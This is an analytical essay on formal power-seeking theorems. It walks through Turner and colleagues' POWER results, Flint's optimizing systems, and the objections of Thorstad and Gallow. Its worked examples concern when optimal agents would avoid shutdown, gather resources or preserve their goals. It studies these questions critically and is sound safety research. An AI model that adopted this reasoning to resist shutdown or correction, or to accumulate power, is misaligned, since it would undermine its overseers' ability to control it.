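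The final definition makes "most" precise. One quantity, such as the POWER of the right room, is greater than or equal to another "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, it is strictly greater for at least as many members as it is strictly smaller. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit votes for the state with more POWER and abstains if the two are equal.

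This condition is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most" suggests, because it holds even when equal numbers of reward functions favour each side. For example, the eight reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the other seven form an orbit. Each counts as a distribution that always produces the same function, so each has its own POWER. Two of the eight give the right room more POWER than the left (those that reward the right room or the right annex), two give the left room more, and four give both rooms the same. The split is two to two even though the right side has strictly more options.

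The reward functions that give 0 to a single state and 1 to all the others form an orbit. If the left room is the state with no reward, an agent there can collect 1 only on every other step, while an agent in the right room collects 1 on every step. The rooms tie under the other seven reward functions, so the right room does better under one and the left room under none. The relation rules out any orbit in which the left room does better under more reward functions than the right room does.

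### Why the larger set of options never loses the count

Proposition 6.6 concerns two states, $s$ and $s'$. If the visit distributions available from $s$ contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from $s'$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most distributions over bounded reward functions, at every discount rate from 0 to 1.

The proof pairs each reward function that favours the smaller set of options with one that favours the larger. Suppose the rewards are 0.9 for the left room, 0.2 for the left annex, 0.4 for the right room and 0.7 for the right annex, with $\gamma = 0.5$. From the left room the agent can average 0.9 by staying put. From the right room it can average at most 0.7, by moving to the annex, so this reward function favours the left.

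Swapping the sides gives a reward of 0.9 in the right room, 0.2 in the right annex, 0.4 in the left room and 0.7 in the left annex. An agent in the right room can stay there and average 0.9, as it could in the left room before the swap. An agent in the left room can get 0.7 by entering the annex, but it has to keep coming back, so it averages only 0.6. Going right is therefore optimal under the swapped reward function.

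The same thing happens for any reward function that votes for the left, because of the following chain of inequalities, in which each term is the best average the agent can achieve from that room:

$$\text{right after} \;\ge\; \text{left before} \;>\; \text{right before} \;\ge\; \text{left after}$$

The first inequality holds because the right side after the swap can match whatever the left side offered before it. The second is the assumption that the left side has the higher value under the original reward function. The third holds because the left side after the swap can match only part of what the right side offered before it. In the example, the four values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6.

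Distinct reward functions have distinct partners, because repeating the swap recovers the original. So each reward function that favors the left has its own partner that favors the right, and at least as many favor the right as the left. The argument uses an involution because a permutation that rotated rewards among three states might give the left side rewards from somewhere else, and the last inequality could then fail.

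The pairing doesn't work in the other direction. Suppose the left room has a reward of 0.4, the left annex 0.7, the right room 0.3 and the right annex 0.65. The right side is then ahead, 0.65 to 0.6. It is still ahead after the swap, 0.7 to about 0.53, so the right side is better under both members of this pair.

The proof for distributions is the same, with averages in place of single values. If a distribution gives the left room more POWER, the swapped distribution gives the right room more. Swapping doesn't change a distribution that treats all states alike, so such a distribution can't give the left room more. That is why the right room's number is at least as high as the left's in every column of the table.

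The proposition's second part covers cases where the larger set contains a non-dominated visit distribution that isn't in the copy, such as settling in the right annex. The reverse claim, that the smaller set has at least as much POWER for most distributions, is then false at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. So the larger set wins some votes and loses none, but it can draw others, as it does in the first of the two orbits above.

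### From better states to better actions

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions available in the same state, using the set of visit distributions that begin with each action. If one action's set contains a copy of the other's, two conclusions follow, each with its own condition.

One conclusion is that, for most bounded distributions, the action with the larger set leads to states with at least as much POWER on average, provided the agent can't return to the choice after taking the action with the smaller set. If the left side had a door back to the start, going left would not give up the options on the right, so it would be a mistake to treat the left side as a separate, smaller set.

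The other conclusion is about what an optimal agent does. Turner and colleagues define the probability that an action is optimal as the chance that a reward function drawn from a given distribution has an optimal policy that takes that action. For most distributions of any kind, the action with the larger set, which is going right in the example, is at least as likely to be optimal as the other.

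The condition here is that the agent can reach the states on either side only by going left or right as its first move, so the swap doesn't change the value of any other option. Suppose that going left is strictly better than going right and at least as good as shutting down. After the swap, going right is worth at least what going left was worth before, going left is worth less than that, and shutdown is worth the same, so going right is now optimal. If shutdown had shared a state with the left side, the swap might have changed shutdown's value too and made it better than both.

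Turner and colleagues apply the proposition informally to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce what the robot can do later, since it can always break an intact vase but can't restore a broken one. Optimal policies therefore tend not to break it immediately. This doesn't require a reward term for the vase or an assumption that the robot values having options.

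The result holds at every discount rate, but its strength varies with the rate. When $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the reward of the next state matters. From the start, that state is the left entrance, the right entrance or shutdown. With independent rewards, each of these is best about a third of the time, and the extra options on the right hardly matter. The proposition remains true because it guarantees only that going right is optimal at least as often as going left.

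The requirement for an exact copy also limits what the propositions can prove about shutdown. By Proposition 6.6, both rooms have at least as much POWER as the shutdown state for most distributions, because staying in a room is a copy of staying shut down. But Proposition 6.9 can't be used to compare shutting down with going right. An agent that shuts down reaches its final state in one step. The swap would need a state on the right where the agent could also settle on its first step, but an agent that goes right must first pass through the entrance.

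Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these symmetries are hard to satisfy. Their main results on avoiding shutdown use average-optimal policies, which maximize long-run average reward, so a temporary delay makes no difference.

### What the propositions do and do not establish

Where the conditions hold, at least half of every orbit gives the larger set of options at least as much POWER as the smaller set, and at least half gives the corresponding action at least as high a probability of being optimal. For an orbit of 40,320 reward functions, that is at least 20,160. The count weights every variant equally, however likely a designer is to choose it. It also ignores the size of the advantage, so a reward function that slightly favours the right counts as much as one that strongly favours the left.

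These results are pairwise comparisons. Proposition 6.6 implies that shutdown has no more POWER than the left room for most distributions, and that the left room has no more than the right room for most distributions. It doesn't follow that most distributions rank all three in that order, because the half of an orbit where one comparison holds need not be the half where the other holds. Turner and colleagues point this out in a footnote.

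The two notions of seeking power, having more POWER and being optimal for more reward functions, agree under the conditions of Proposition 6.9. In other environments, the action that leads to more POWER can be suboptimal for most reward functions.

An agent in these theorems also has an easier task than most real machines. It knows its current state and follows an optimal policy in an environment with finitely many states. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalize "highly intelligent agents". Any argument from the theorems to actual systems relies heavily on that modelling choice. Turner and Tadepalli later noted in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

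Turner and colleagues listed both limitations in the original paper. They expected the main conclusions to generalize but cautioned that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. Resources do not appear in either proposition. To apply the propositions to money or computing power, one would need a model in which the agent's options from a state with more of the resource contain a copy of its options from a state with less.

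The theorems don't show that seeking power harms others, because their environments contain only one agent that makes choices. A model could include a person as part of the environment, with fixed responses to the agent's actions, but it wouldn't measure what that person could still achieve. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to take power away from others.

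## Optimality and far-sightedness compared with eventual convergence

Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to the comparison between shutdown and going right in the eight-state example, because going right takes an extra step. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by considering an agent that cares only about the long run, for which the extra step makes no difference.

Flint's definition similarly concerns the long run, since an optimizing system may take any amount of time to reach its target set. But reliable convergence is not enough for the results on shutdown to apply, because they also assume that the agent does as well as possible in the long run, and a system can converge without doing so.

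### Recurrent state distributions

A recurrent state distribution gives the share of time that a policy spends in each state over an unlimited future. It is the limit of a rescaled visit distribution:

$$d^{\pi,s} = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} (1-\gamma)\, f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$$

The entries of a visit distribution add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the entries of $d^{\pi,s}$ add up to 1. States that the agent only passes through have entries of zero in $d^{\pi,s}$. For example, an agent that goes right spends one step in the right entrance, so that state's entry in the visit distribution is $\gamma$. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, this entry shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

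From the start state, the agent can reach six recurrent state distributions. It can end up permanently in shutdown, the left room, the right room or the right annex, or it can divide its time equally between the left room and left annex or between the right room and right annex.

A policy's average reward is each state's reward multiplied by the share of time the policy spends there, summed over all states. A policy is average-optimal if no other policy achieves a higher average from any state.

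Proposition 6.12 uses these distributions to compare POWER at $\gamma = 1$. If the recurrent state distributions available from state $s$ contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from $s'$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most bounded distributions over reward functions. Here, a non-dominated distribution is one that is strictly best in average reward for some reward function. The right room ($s$) and shutdown ($s'$) meet the proposition's condition because swapping the two states turns "shut down forever" into "stay in the right room forever", which the agent can do from the right room. The agent can also settle in the right annex from there, an option the copy doesn't include, so the reverse claim is false.

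Theorem 6.13 concerns behaviour and compares two sets of recurrent state distributions available from the same state, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. It also assumes that none of the agent's other non-dominated distributions shares a state with either set, so that swapping the smaller set with its copy can't change the value of a third option. Under these conditions, for most distributions over reward functions, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller to contain an average-optimal outcome.

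Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to any single state in which the agent can settle. If there is at least one other such state, then for most distributions, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be average-optimal as ending up in the given state. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim is false. The proof swaps the given state with one of the others.

When rewards are independent and uniform, shutdown is average-optimal in the eight-state example about 24% of the time. The figure would be exactly 25% if the agent had to settle in one of four states, but alternating between the left room and its annex is sometimes better than settling in any of them.

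### From the corollary to shutdown

The corollary describes where average-optimal agents end up, not which states they pass through on the way. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle forever in the centre of a room. The corollary implies that average-optimal robots tend not to stay there, but they may still cross the centre on the way to somewhere else.

Shutdown differs because it is a terminal state, so an agent that ends up anywhere else never entered it. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

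This step depends on shutdown being permanent. Suppose operators switch a machine off for a week of repairs, then restart it with the same goal and the same options. The week doesn't affect the machine's average reward over an unlimited future, so the corollary doesn't imply that an average-optimal agent would avoid the interruption. An agent that discounts future reward would generally lose some discounted reward because of the delay.

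The argument also requires that survival lead to outcomes that death does not. Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but ignoring its usual score. In their version, the "game over" screen shows the final state of the board. If a ghost would catch the player on the left, going left leads to one such screen, while going elsewhere keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes available. For most reward functions, going left does not lead to the best outcome.

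Filan asked Turner on AXRP what would happen if the game always ended with the same screen. Turner replied that average-optimal policies would then not necessarily tend to prefer staying alive. Every policy would have the same long-run average reward, however long the player survived, because every game would end on that screen. Filan suggested that such far-sighted agents were a bad model of how a smart agent would behave. Turner agreed and proposed looking instead at agents with a discount rate very close to 1, which care a good deal about the future but still give some weight to the steps before the end.

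### Discount rates just below 1

Part of the result also holds for these agents. If one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at $\gamma = 1$, it also does so at every discount rate sufficiently close to 1, because POWER is continuous there.

How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the environment and the reward distribution. Suppose an agent must walk through 100 states, each with a reward of 0, before choosing between two rooms with independent uniform rewards. At the start of the walk, the agent's POWER is $\frac{2}{3}\gamma^{100}$. If shutdown also has a uniform reward, its POWER is 1/2. The start of the walk therefore has more POWER than shutdown only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.997, and a longer walk would move this threshold closer to 1.

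The theorem and the corollary are harder to extend because they concern which policies are optimal. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to connect the probability of being average-optimal with the probability of being optimal at rates close to 1. One reason the two can differ is that policies with the same average reward can have different discounted totals. In the earlier example of a robot in a hall, suppose both rooms have a reward of 1. The left room is one step away and the right room two. Going left and going right both have an average reward of 1, so both are average-optimal. But their discounted totals are $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, so going left is strictly better at every rate between 0 and 1.

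For any given reward function, the set of optimal policies stops changing once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues define the optimal policies at $\gamma = 1$ as that final set. In the hall, it contains only the policy of going left, while the average-optimal set contains both policies.

For rewards between $b$ and $c$, the earlier bound on the difference in POWER between two states that can reach each other in one step becomes

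$$\big|\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) - \text{POWER}(s',\gamma)\big| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma)$$

This is because an agent in the worse-placed state can move to the other state and then act as it would have if it had started there. The move takes one step, which has weight $1-\gamma$ in the weighted average, and the agent loses at most $c-b$ on that step, so the difference is at most $(1-\gamma)(c-b)$. If two states are ten such reversible steps apart, the difference is at most ten times that, or 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.999$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

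This limits what the theorems imply about resources. A robot that can always connect to or disconnect from a charger in one step has almost as much POWER when disconnected as when connected. The difference grows only if the charger might be gone later or takes a long time to reach.

### A target set as a reward function

To apply the theorems to an optimizing system, we need to know whether it is optimal for something, but every system is in a trivial sense. A ball in a valley has no alternatives, so a model of it has one action in each state, and its only policy is optimal for every reward function. Turner similarly pointed out on AXRP that any behaviour counts as maximizing a goal that assigns 1 to the exact history that occurred and 0 to every other. Calling a system optimal is informative only when the model includes other things the system could have done and the reward function is fixed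 in advance.

So take a system that does contain an agent, such as Flint's robot with the goal of getting a ball to the bottom of a valley, and model it as a Markov decision process. The natural reward function assigns 1 to every state in the target set $G$ and 0 to every other state:

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Average reward is then the long-run fraction of time that the system spends in the target set, and this can't exceed 1. If a policy is certain to reach the target set and stay there, it has an average of exactly 1, because the finite number of steps before arrival has no effect on the average. No policy can do better. Every policy of this kind is therefore average-optimal from every starting point in the basin. (The formal definition also requires it to do as well as possible from states outside the basin, where Flint's definition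 sets no requirement.)

In this limited sense, a perfectly reliable optimizing system is optimal, but so are many very different policies. The robot could roll the ball to the bottom and stop. It could first collect spare parts, build a fence around the valley and disable its own off switch. It could do nothing for a year and then roll the ball down. If the ball stays at the bottom without help, the robot could shut itself down after finishing. Each of these policies has an average reward of 1 if it is certain to succeed.

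Average optimality and the basin definition both rank the expansive and modest policies equally. The theorems don't break this tie, because they count an action as optimal if at least one optimal policy takes it. Both "collect spare parts" and "roll the ball down" are therefore optimal first actions for this reward function. The tie arises for the same reason as in Pac-Man with a single final screen, where the player's choices also don't affect the long-run outcome.

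However, the tie depends on success being certain. Flint's definition requires only a tendency to reach the target, and few physical systems are certain to succeed at anything. If gathering resources raises the probability of success even slightly, an average-optimal agent will choose a policy that gathers them, unless another policy does at least as well.

### What delay costs

Suppose that a policy has probability $p$ of reaching the target after $n$ steps and staying there, and that if it fails it never gets there. Its expected discounted reward is

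$$p\,(\gamma^n + \gamma^{n+1} + \gamma^{n+2} + \dots) = \frac{p\,\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

Each extra step multiplies this total by $\gamma$. If two policies are both certain to succeed, the one with the shorter route is strictly better at every discount rate between 0 and 1. Discounting therefore breaks the tie in the robot's case in favour of going straight to the task, because a detour to collect spare parts that improve neither speed nor reliability only lowers the total.

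Acquiring resources can save an agent time overall. If an agent is 100 steps from its target and can spend 10 steps building a cart that reduces the rest of the journey to 40, it arrives after 50 steps. Building the cart is then better at every discount rate between 0 and 1, so even an impatient agent has a reason to build it first.

When resources improve reliability at the cost of time, the answer depends on the discount rate. The following numbers are invented for illustration and come from none of the papers. A direct route succeeds with probability 0.90. Gathering resources first takes 10 extra steps and raises the probability to 0.99. If the direct route takes $n$ steps, gathering is better when

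$$0.99\,\gamma^{n+10} > 0.90\,\gamma^n, \quad\text{or}\quad 0.99\,\gamma^{10} > 0.90$$

This holds when $\gamma$ is above about 0.9905. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the left side of the second inequality is about 0.895, so the direct route is slightly better. At $\gamma = 0.995$ it is about 0.942, and gathering is clearly better. If gathering took 100 extra steps instead of 10, $\gamma$ would have to exceed about 0.99905.

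An agent that maximizes average reward compares only the two reliabilities, 0.99 and 0.90, so it gathers first whether gathering takes 10 steps or 10 million. Average reward is therefore a demanding assumption, since it implies that the agent will accept any finite delay for any gain in reliability.

A basin definition doesn't penalize delay either, but it doesn't require the system to take the better route. A system that goes directly and succeeds nine times out of ten could reasonably count as having a tendency to reach its target, and so could one that gathers first. On Flint's account, the second system might be more robust and so further along the scale of optimization, but the definition doesn't imply that a system will move along that scale. An average-optimal agent, by contrast, has to choose the 0.99 route because it gives a better average.

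### When seeking POWER is a detour

Even a maximizing agent doesn't always seek POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 at $\gamma = 1$, and going northeast leads to a state with POWER 2/3. But when rewards are independent and uniform, going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and going northeast with probability 2/3.

A layout with three rooms reproduces these numbers. Going north leads to room A, where the agent can stay or move on to room B. Going northeast leads directly to B. From B, the agent can't return to A, but it can stay or move on to room C, which it can't leave. An agent in A can therefore settle in the best of three rooms, for an average reward of 3/4, while an agent in B can choose between only two, for an average of 2/3.

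Going north is optimal when A is the best room, which happens a third of the time. When B or C is best, an agent that goes north gets less reward, because it spends a step in A and reaches the better room one step later.

The probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 use the limit of discounted optimality, where a delay of one step still breaks ties. Under average optimality, the extra step does not lower average reward, and an agent in A can still reach whichever room is best, so going north is optimal for every reward function. Going northeast is average-optimal only when B or C is at least as good as A, which still has a probability of 2/3. Whether gaining POWER is a detour therefore depends on whether the optimality criterion penalizes delay.

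Turner gave a more familiar version on AXRP, in which you can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and could spend a step upgrading your device to reach that place too. The upgrade would slightly increase your power, but for most destinations you would do better to teleport right away.

Turner and colleagues say the mismatch arises because POWER depends on the mean of the optimal values, whereas the probability of being optimal behaves more like a median. An upgrade that is very valuable for a few goals can raise the mean even if it wastes time for most goals.

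### Systems that behave the same way whatever the goal

Most physical systems are not optimal for anything interesting, so the variant of POWER based on the best policy an agent knows may seem a better match for them. This variant uses a rule that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would follow. Ordinary POWER is the special case in which the rule always returns an optimal policy.

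Flint's square-root program has one fixed target. It behaves the same way whatever the reward function is, so the rule always returns the same policy. If rewards are independent and uniform, the reward at every state the program might visit averages 1/2, and so does any weighted average of those rewards. The program therefore scores 1/2 on this measure from every starting point, as does any policy that doesn't depend on the reward function, including acting at random.

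By this measure, every position is equally good for the program. More memory or a faster processor would not raise its score either, as long as it kept computing the same square root. A more powerful position helps only an agent that would use it differently for different goals, and a system can always converge on its target without that flexibility. Turner and Tadepalli's later work on retargetability covers decision procedures that are not optimal but do respond to a change of goal.

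Turner and colleagues also don't prove a counterpart to theorem 6.13 for the suboptimal measure, which would show which actions a suboptimal agent will tend to take. Replacing optimal POWER with the suboptimal measure therefore doesn't extend the conclusions about shutdown to systems that merely converge.

### Reaching a target and holding it

The indicator reward treats a target as something to hold indefinitely. Suppose a policy reaches the target at step 100, stays there for a million steps and then loses it for good. Its average reward is 0, the same as that of a policy that never reaches the target. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ would value the policy at about 37% of the maximum. Nearly all of the shortfall would come from the first 100 steps, since the steps after the loss have almost no weight.

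No real system stays in its target set forever. With Flint's optional time limit $T$, such systems would still count as optimizing, even though their average reward over an unlimited future is 0. Average reward is therefore no longer the right comparison if we adopt the limit.

With a finite time limit, delay can again reduce the expected reward, even without discounting. Suppose the reward counts every step in the target set before time $T$, and the agent again chooses between a direct route with a success rate of 0.90 and gathering first, with a success rate of 0.99. If the direct route would leave $L$ steps after arrival, its expected reward is $0.90L$, while gathering first has an expected reward of $0.99(L-10)$. Gathering is better only if $L$ is greater than 110. If the reward depends only on being in the target set at time $T$, the 10 extra steps don't reduce the expected reward as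 long as the agent can still arrive in time.

Other goals require the system to reach the target only once. A program that prints the square root of two has finished its task once the answer appears on the screen, even if someone then turns the computer off. Modeling this with rewards on states requires each state to include whether the system has already succeeded. Every state after success then has a reward of 1, so shutdown at that point is as good as any other continuation.

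Under either kind of goal, permanent shutdown before the agent reaches the target usually prevents success, so an agent that maximizes has a reason to avoid it. After that, an agent that had to reach the target only once has no further reason to stay on, while one that has to hold the target has a reason only if the target would be lost without it. A ball at the bottom of a valley stays there when the robot is switched off, but a heated room cools down when the heating stops. Repeated disturbances can also give an agent that has to hold the target a reason to stay on, for example if someone keeps moving the ball.

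## Distributions over reward functions compared with a single target

The indicator reward gives an optimizing system a single reward function, whereas the theorems compare a reward function with its permutations. To apply the theorems to a system with one target, we need to know how those permutations relate to that system.

### Counting every permutation equally

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, but the count behind "most" doesn't account for this. Take two reward functions in the eight-state environment that are paired by swapping the sides, one favouring the left and the other the right. If a designer will choose one of them, with a 99% chance of choosing the one that favours the left, the count for the pair is still one to one, but the agent will almost certainly go left.

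Unequal weights weaken the result gradually. Suppose no reward function that favours the left is more than $k$ times as likely as its partner. Since the partners are all different and all favour the right,

$$\Pr(\text{right is better}) \ge \frac{1}{k}\,\Pr(\text{left is better})$$

At $k = 1$, the right side is at least as likely as the left to be better. At $k = 3$, the right side may be better in as few as a quarter of the cases where the two sides differ, and at $k = 99$, in as few as 1%.

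Counting the members of an orbit equally is equivalent to drawing one of them uniformly at random. This describes someone who knows which values the reward function contains but has no idea which states they belong to. If a person's beliefs treat all states alike, the theorems apply to those beliefs directly. Otherwise, the theorems guarantee their conclusion for at least half of the permuted versions of those beliefs, but the person's actual beliefs may not be among them.

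### When the reward function is known

Turner and colleagues point out that their results don't depend on uncertainty about the agent's goal. The theorems also cover every individual reward function, but they only establish a fact about its orbit. To learn what an agent with that reward function will do, one has to work out its optimal policy, which may be to shut down immediately.

In Thorstad's example in the eight-state environment, the agent gets a reward of 3 for shutdown, 2 for the left room and left annex, 1 for the right room and right annex, and 0 for the start and the two entrances. Shutting down is optimal at every discount rate because it gives the highest available reward from the next step onward.

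Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of the right-hand states gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and a far-sighted agent with those rewards goes right. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of the left-hand states instead gives (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), and a far-sighted agent goes left.

Because some of the rewards are equal, the orbit has only 1,680 distinct members. Shutdown is average-optimal under 470 of them, or about 28%, including ties with other outcomes. Under the other 1,210, average-optimal agents avoid it. Thorstad's agent still shuts down because its reward function is one of the 470.

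### Thorstad's inertness objection

Thorstad concludes that facts about permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent maximizes its own values, so what it would do with permuted values reveals little about how it will behave. (He writes of involutions, whereas Turner and colleagues' definition of "most" counts all permutations, but the objection applies equally to both.)

He then considers a more charitable reading, in which the theorems are about agents that could easily have existed instead. An agent that prefers shutdown seems to do so by luck, since most permutations of its rewards favour staying on. A slightly different design or training environment might have produced one of those permutations. If people train many such agents, they should then expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

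Thorstad doubts that the permuted values could easily have come about. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, outcomes he values at 1 and −100. He finds it implausible that different parents, genes and upbringing could easily have left him with the two values reversed. Suppose he could also blackmail or murder her, and he values those outcomes at −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, 18 make a crime the best option. The share of permutations that favour crime has risen from one half to three quarters, but he is hardly any likelier to commit a crime.

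The example works because people don't acquire values at random from their upbringing. Applying it to machines requires a similar claim about training. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent whose training data and capacity for moral learning were both far from perfect could still reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent might reach that conclusion and not act on it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation and grants that someone could argue that such agents would lack the motivation, a question the theorems don't settle.

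### Uncertainty about the goal

There appears to be no published reply to the inertness objection yet. The best reply available is that designers may not know which goal their chosen training process will produce. For them, the other goals that training might produce are real possibilities, so it matters how many of those goals would give a system reason to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues had this kind of uncertainty in mind. They mention someone who expects to deploy a system in a known environment without knowing the exact form of its reward, and someone reasoning about future agents whose details are still unknown. They concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which an equal count leaves out, but add that it may be hard to find a member of the orbit that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

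To gauge the strength of the reply, suppose that training gives an agent Thorstad's rewards with probability $q$ and otherwise assigns the same eight numbers to states at random. The probability that an average-optimal agent has to avoid shutdown is then about $0.72(1-q)$, which is 36% at $q = 0.5$ and 0.7% at $q = 0.99$. The 0.72 is calculated from the orbit, but $q$ has to be estimated from evidence about training.

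Even the random part is a strong assumption. Training errors might mostly produce goals close to the intended one. For example, the right annex might get the highest reward instead of the right room, and the agent would still go right. An orbit gives a near miss like this no more weight than a complete reversal.

The weights could also be unequal in a way that favors avoiding shutdown. People rarely build a machine whose best possible outcome is to be off, so reward functions like Thorstad's may be rarer in practice than in their orbits. Avoiding shutdown would then be common because of what people want machines for, not because of any symmetry in the environment.

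In a 2024 paper, Thorstad calls the theorems' lack of assumptions about designers "designer neutrality". He wants to know what will happen given the choices human designers will make, and he argues that a theorem that omits those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment. Choosing the right reward function may be difficult, but he thinks that claim needs its own argument. He seems right, since the reply from uncertainty is only as strong as the evidence that training spreads probability widely over goals.

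### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what would follow if the goals of an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, were drawn at random. He represents her desires by a function that assigns a number to every possible world, or way things might turn out. Sia is rational, so she chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

Gallow counts Sia's desires as randomly sampled if they meet three conditions: every world has the same expected value to her, the possible values for each world are symmetric about that expected value, and learning how much she desires some worlds reveals nothing about how much she desires the others. For some results, he also assumes that the values follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every world. Like equal weights on an orbit, this assumption treats all outcomes alike.

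Gallow describes outcomes more finely than Turner and colleagues do. In what he calls a grand-world decision, a world includes the choice that led to it, so different acts never lead to the same world. He classes Turner and colleagues' work among the models that assume a small-world decision, in which different acts can lead to the same world. Suppose Sia most wants to calculate digits of π, and she could take a break to put humanity's atoms to other uses. She might prefer not to interrupt her calculations, and Gallow thinks a realistic model should allow for that preference.

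In a one-off decision, an agent with randomly sampled desires is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, whatever the acts are, because the difference between their expected utilities is distributed symmetrically about zero. So if the agent has no further choices to make afterwards, it is as likely to prefer leaving a resource alone as acquiring it.

With three or more acts, some can be likelier than others to be the best. If the desires are normally distributed, the spread of possible expected utilities for act A is proportional to

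$$\|P_A\| = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if Sia performs A. An act that is certain to lead to one world scores 1, and an act that leads to any of four worlds with equal probability scores 0.5, because averaging over several independent values brings the result closer to the mean. If Sia has one act of the certain kind and two of the four-world kind, the certain act is the best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. (The certain act is also the worst 40% of the time.) Sia therefore has a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. The bias has a limit, since in a grand-world decision with $n$ acts, each act has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of being chosen. For three acts that is 25%.

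Later choices can produce a stronger bias. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes and she has to take the last if she gets that far. If her desires are normally distributed, the first prize is her favourite a tenth of the time, so she waits on the first day with 90% probability. Gallow finds a bias toward keeping choices open both in agents that choose a plan and stick to it and in agents that predict what their later selves will choose, though its size may differ between them.

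Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia will soon choose between $a$ and $b$, and she could first adopt new desires that would make her choose $a$. If she keeps her present desires, she will get whichever she likes better. So she compares one random value with the higher of two others, and if all three have the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow doesn't claim that it always does, and he accepts that changing one's desires is rational in many situations.

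### How weak the biases are

Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, better technology, cognitive enhancement or acquiring resources. He uses Russian roulette to show that keeping choices open can conflict with staying alive. In each round, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game and keeps her alive, or she can play and risk a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. An agent that is equally likely to adopt any complete plan will probably play, because most plans begin that way. In a ten-round game, ten of the eleven plans do.

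Gallow's biases can also conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that plans to seek power have an advantage because there are more of them, but a disadvantage because they are less predictable. He had no idea which would prevail in the case under discussion.

He also doubts whether Sia would eliminate humanity. A plan to do so might depend on how people responded, which would leave a lot to chance. A future without people might offer her fewer choices, since other agents tend to force her to make decisions. Her bias toward keeping her desires might lead her to resist being shut down for modification, but people might help her satisfy those desires.

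An agent can be biased toward an act and still be unlikely to choose it. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

When readers of his draft objected to how he spread probabilities over desires, Gallow asked them what the right way would be. This is a fair challenge to anyone who hopes to draw general conclusions from ignorance about an agent's goals. He recommends empirical work on which desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

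### A single small target

Flint's definition concerns a single target set, so it avoids Thorstad's objection, but it provides no basis for claims about what most targets require. A machine that turns itself off from any starting state, and does so again whenever someone restarts it, is an optimizing system whose target is shutdown.

The definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin. This might make up for the missing distribution, because a small target leaves out most outcomes and so probably leaves out shutdown. The following example, which is not from any of the papers, tests that idea.

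Suppose a system can end up in any of 10 states, one of which is shutdown, and has to settle in its target set. The reward function assigns 1 to states in the target set and 0 to the others. Its orbit, the set of functions produced by permuting the states, contains one function for each possible target set of the same size. Weighting these functions equally is therefore the same as choosing a target set of that size uniformly at random.

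| States in the target | Possible targets | Require avoiding shutdown | Require shutdown | Allow either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 252 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

A smaller target makes it more likely that the system has to avoid shutdown, but only if we assume the target is drawn at random. For one system with a known target, the target's size doesn't determine whether the system has to avoid shutdown, because a target that contains only shutdown is just as small as the nine one-state targets that exclude it.

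If each system is equally likely to settle in any state of its target set, the size of the target also has no effect on how often systems shut down. Half of the five-state targets include shutdown, and a system with such a target shuts down one time in five, so the overall chance is 10%, the same as for one-state targets. But half of the systems with five-state targets could accept shutdown if someone wanted it, compared with a tenth of those with one-state targets.

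These percentages also depend on equal weights. If designers were nine times as likely to choose shutdown as any other single state, half of the one-state systems they built would have to shut down. The percentages also depend on counting shutdown as one state, which Thorstad challenges with an example in which many states replace the single shutdown state.

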